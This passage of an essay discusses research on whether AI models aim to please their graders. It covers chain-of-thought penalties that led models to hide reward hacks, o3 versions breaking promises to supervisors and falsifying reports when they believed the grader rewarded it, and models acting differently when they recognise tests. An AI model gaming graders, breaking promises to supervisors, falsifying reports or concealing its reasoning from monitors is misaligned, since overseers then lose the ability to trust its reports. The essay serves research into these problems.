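| Hacks it didn't mention | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On this assumption, unmentioned hacks quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. A display that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a 61% improvement even though the model was hacking more.

A model can reduce a penalty like this by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them. Writing less lets it keep the reward from the shortcuts, so training can favour this even if the model has no aim of hiding anything. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in another model. Google cites the episode to illustrate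 why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the training signal in around 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and this was at least its second such incident. An operator can't tell whether this happened by reading the model's reasoning, so it helps to know how the developer trained the model.

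### Pleasing the grader or doing what developers want

If an agent's statements may leave out its aim, researchers can go back to its behaviour, but then they face the CoinRun problem again. A good grader rewards what the developers want, so a model that tries to earn the grader's reward will usually behave just like one that tries to do what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

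More observation of the same kind wouldn't show whether the model aims to please its grader or to serve its developers. In CoinRun, researchers separated the agent's possible goals by moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed about its grader. The two aims predict different behaviour once the model believes that its grader and its developers disagree. If a model that aims to please its grader would then break a promise 90% of the time, and one that aims to serve its developers 10% of the time, a single broken promise multiplies the odds of the first aim over the second by 9.

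Unlike the observer of the medical assistant, the researchers also didn't have to guess the important belief, because they tried to set it themselves. But the test works only to the extent that they got the model to hold that belief.

### Teaching a model what its grader likes

To give models a new belief, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of each model on made-up documents, including news articles, academic papers and internal memos, written as though the belief were true. Putting the claim in the prompt would have been easier, but a model may not believe an odd claim that it reads there, or may recognise it as part of a test. Each copy learned from about 9,200 documents, half about one party's preference and half about another's. The documents described only what each party liked. If they had also described AI models following those preferences, a copy might simply have imitated those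 models.

Most of the preferences concerned trivial points of Python programming style, such as whether to build a list with an explicit loop or a one-line comprehension, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors gracefully or stop at once. None of these choices has a correct answer, so a model has little reason to prefer either option except that somebody wants it.

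The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law that the researchers expected to matter least.

In early trials, the documents gave only one party's preference, and this didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law, and started using comprehensions. In the same way, a model might learn that its grader likes comprehensions and use them because it infers that users like them too. So the final documents always put two parties in conflict, and a second copy of the model learned the same preferences the other way round. The measure was

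gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

where R is the share of answers that use comprehensions. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, one that always follows users has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. If a model simply likes comprehensions, that raises both rates and tends to cancel out.

To average over several features, the researchers replaced each rate R with its log odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), which keeps a large change in a rare habit from looking small. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5.2, while a rise from 50% to 54%, also four percentage points, multiplies them by only about 1.2.

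### Trying the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model is aiming at, so the researchers first trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to have known aims. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For the grader-pleasing model, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points.

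The method did less well with the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on average on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues think the training was at fault, because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing habit took hold least firmly. The trained model favoured users more than the original did, which supports their explanation. Still, an observer who looked only at the sign of its gap would have wrongly concluded that it aimed to please the grader, so comparing related models is safer than relying on a single measurement.

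Redwood Research supplied two more models, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks because their training rewarded any solution that passed the tests. For the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that the gpt-oss model had absorbed the training more strongly. These results are a useful check because Højmark and colleagues hadn't trained either model.

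### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions, making 144 copies in all.

The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose during training whether the opposing party was users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between those other parties changed much less. If later versions had merely become more responsive to anything in the documents, those gaps should have grown too. The gap in favour of the grader rose clearly on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

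The researchers then used a more serious conflict. The model needed a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but it first had to promise a supervisor not to use the tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| What the documents said | A grader-pleasing model would | A leadership-following model would | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
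|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Break the promise | Keep it | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Keep the promise | Break it | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Both versions tended to behave as a grader-pleasing model would, but only the late one did so strongly. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

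The late version broke its promise at close to this 87% rate before it had learned from any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing didn't create the habit. The belief that the grader rewards honesty nearly removed it. If an operator had seen only the model with that second belief, the display might have read "keeps its promises", which would have been right 91% of the time for as long as the model kept that belief.

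Sometimes the written reasoning did reveal the aim. In one run, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke its promise. In another, it remembered which quotation marks the grader liked but not which ones the leadership liked. The second run suggests a different explanation for some of the results. A model may follow one party's wishes because it remembers them better, without having chosen between the parties. Højmark and colleagues considered several similar explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and concluded that none could adequately explain the increase.

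### What the experiment leaves open

The evidence about training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and doesn't show how o3 behaved after safety training. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the documents to work, and the models didn't always recall them in complicated tasks. If a new model had a gap of zero, it would be hard to tell whether it didn't care about its grader or hadn't used what it had learned.

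Training on the documents also produces a new model, but the conclusions are about the old one. The researchers assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. Results from the models with known aims give this some support, but the researchers didn't compare the old and new models broadly on unrelated tasks.

The method can separate only the aims that someone has thought to put in conflict, a limit it shares with the policy graphs and their lists of desires. A model that wants its grader's approval as an end in itself and one that wants it to avoid being modified would both side with the grader here. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. An operator would want to know which motive a model had, because different motives could lead to different behaviour once no grader was present.

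### When a model recognises a test

Højmark and colleagues had good reason to leave the preferences out of the prompt. When they included them, one model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, though its action alone looked like loyalty to users. Other models decided that the conflict was a trap or a test and chose accordingly.

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI wrote that models' awareness of being in an evaluation had already influenced the results of tests of their behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such results to predict what an agent will do in real use. Let b_T be how often a model misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test, and b_U how often it does so when it thinks it is in real use. If it recognises a share q of tests and mistakes a share m of real uses for tests, then

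rate in tests = q b_T + (1 − q) b_U

rate in use = m b_T + (1 − m) b_U.

In an invented example with b_T at 1%, b_U at 20%, q at 90% and m at 10%, the model misbehaves in 2.9% of tests and 18.1% of real uses. Running more tests of the same kind would not solve this problem, because it would make the estimate of the 2.9% more precise but would not measure the 18.1%. If b_T and b_U were equal, the model's ability to recognise tests would not bias the results.

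The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that early versions of the model speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their output to suit it. Anthropic's monitor also detected awareness of being graded that the model did not write down, which a tester would miss by discarding only the runs in which the model writes about grading. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the model took the test for real use. The monitor's results come from training, so they don't measure how often the model recognises a safety test or how differently it behaves in use.

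Earlier studies reviewed by Summerfield and colleagues found that models can distinguish evaluations from real conversations very well when asked to. They may not do this unprompted, and a model that does may not act on it.

Changing a belief through training avoids part of the difficulty, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure how long this will work, since a more capable model might detect that someone planted the belief.

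### Apes, schemes and oranges

Words like "seeking" and "promise" come from descriptions of people, and Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think researchers often use such words too freely. They criticise studies of whether AI systems "scheme", meaning pursue misaligned goals covertly and strategically, by comparing them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

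A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". People took this as the invention of a phrase. But researchers of the time mostly wrote down the signs that impressed them, without working out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's most famous "sentence" was a string of 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace suggested that the apes made lots of signs because doing so brought the treat sooner.

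Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on striking excerpts, a lack of control conditions and no clear theory of what would count as evidence. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it find out that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes acted against its developers. It might have been scheming, or it might have been following a very forceful instruction. Summerfield and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI systems can scheme, and they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

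The best reply to critics is that a striking excerpt can be a useful early warning, and that later experiments can supply the controls. Højmark and colleagues did much of what their critics ask for. They reversed the preferences, included a party that should hardly matter and tried the method on models with known aims. They acknowledge that their printed excerpts are hand-picked, but the main result doesn't depend on them. A critic could still object that "reward-seeking" sounds like a general drive, when the experiment measured how models responded to beliefs about a grader in a narrow range of tasks. Højmark and colleagues partly agree, since they treat reward-seeking as a property a model has in a particular range of situations. Such distinctions matter in practice because developers have reported misconduct by their own agents without being able to determine the motive.

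Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and desires if we can explain its behaviour well by assuming that it has them, a view close to Dennett's intentional stance. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They defend the idea that a model is like a library, which passes on what people have written, but point out that models seem able to use new names for new things. This is hard to explain if models are like libraries, but easy if they have beliefs, desires and intentions. An interpretationist can accept that models have these states without supposing that they are conscious.

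An interpretationist treats an agent's statement of its aims, such as "I want to keep my promises", as behaviour to explain, and doesn't have to accept it as true. If the agent keeps its promises only when it thinks the grader rewards honesty, then a desire for approval explains both what it says and what it does better than a desire to keep promises.

Summerfield and colleagues could answer that an explanation based on desires will fit almost any behaviour unless someone compares it with a more mundane one. Interpretationists can accept that this comparison is a fair demand, and the more mundane explanation may mention desires too. Summerfield and colleagues themselves describe the apes as signing until they got what they wanted. Terrace's work undermined the claim that Nim was forming sentences, but not the claim that he wanted an orange, and that second claim predicts his behaviour rather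 well.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations, but they find the evidence inconclusive about whether models also have stable dispositions to act. This doubt matters to an operator because a model whose aims shift with the wording of a prompt is hard to predict, even if it has internal representations.

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, an agent that prints "I'll fix the function that reads dates" hasn't stated an aim. One reply, from Lederman and Mahowald's defence of the library view, is that a model's text can inherit its meaning from the human writing it derives from. The sentence would then mean what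 it seems to mean, but the agent might still not have the aim it states.

Even if Hattangadi and Schoubye are right, an operator could use the sentence to predict what the agent will do, by checking how often it fixes the function after printing the sentence. A barometer is useful in the same way, though it doesn't mean anything by its reading. But the agent's record of doing what it writes may be a poor guide once its training, its task or its beliefs about who is checking have changed.
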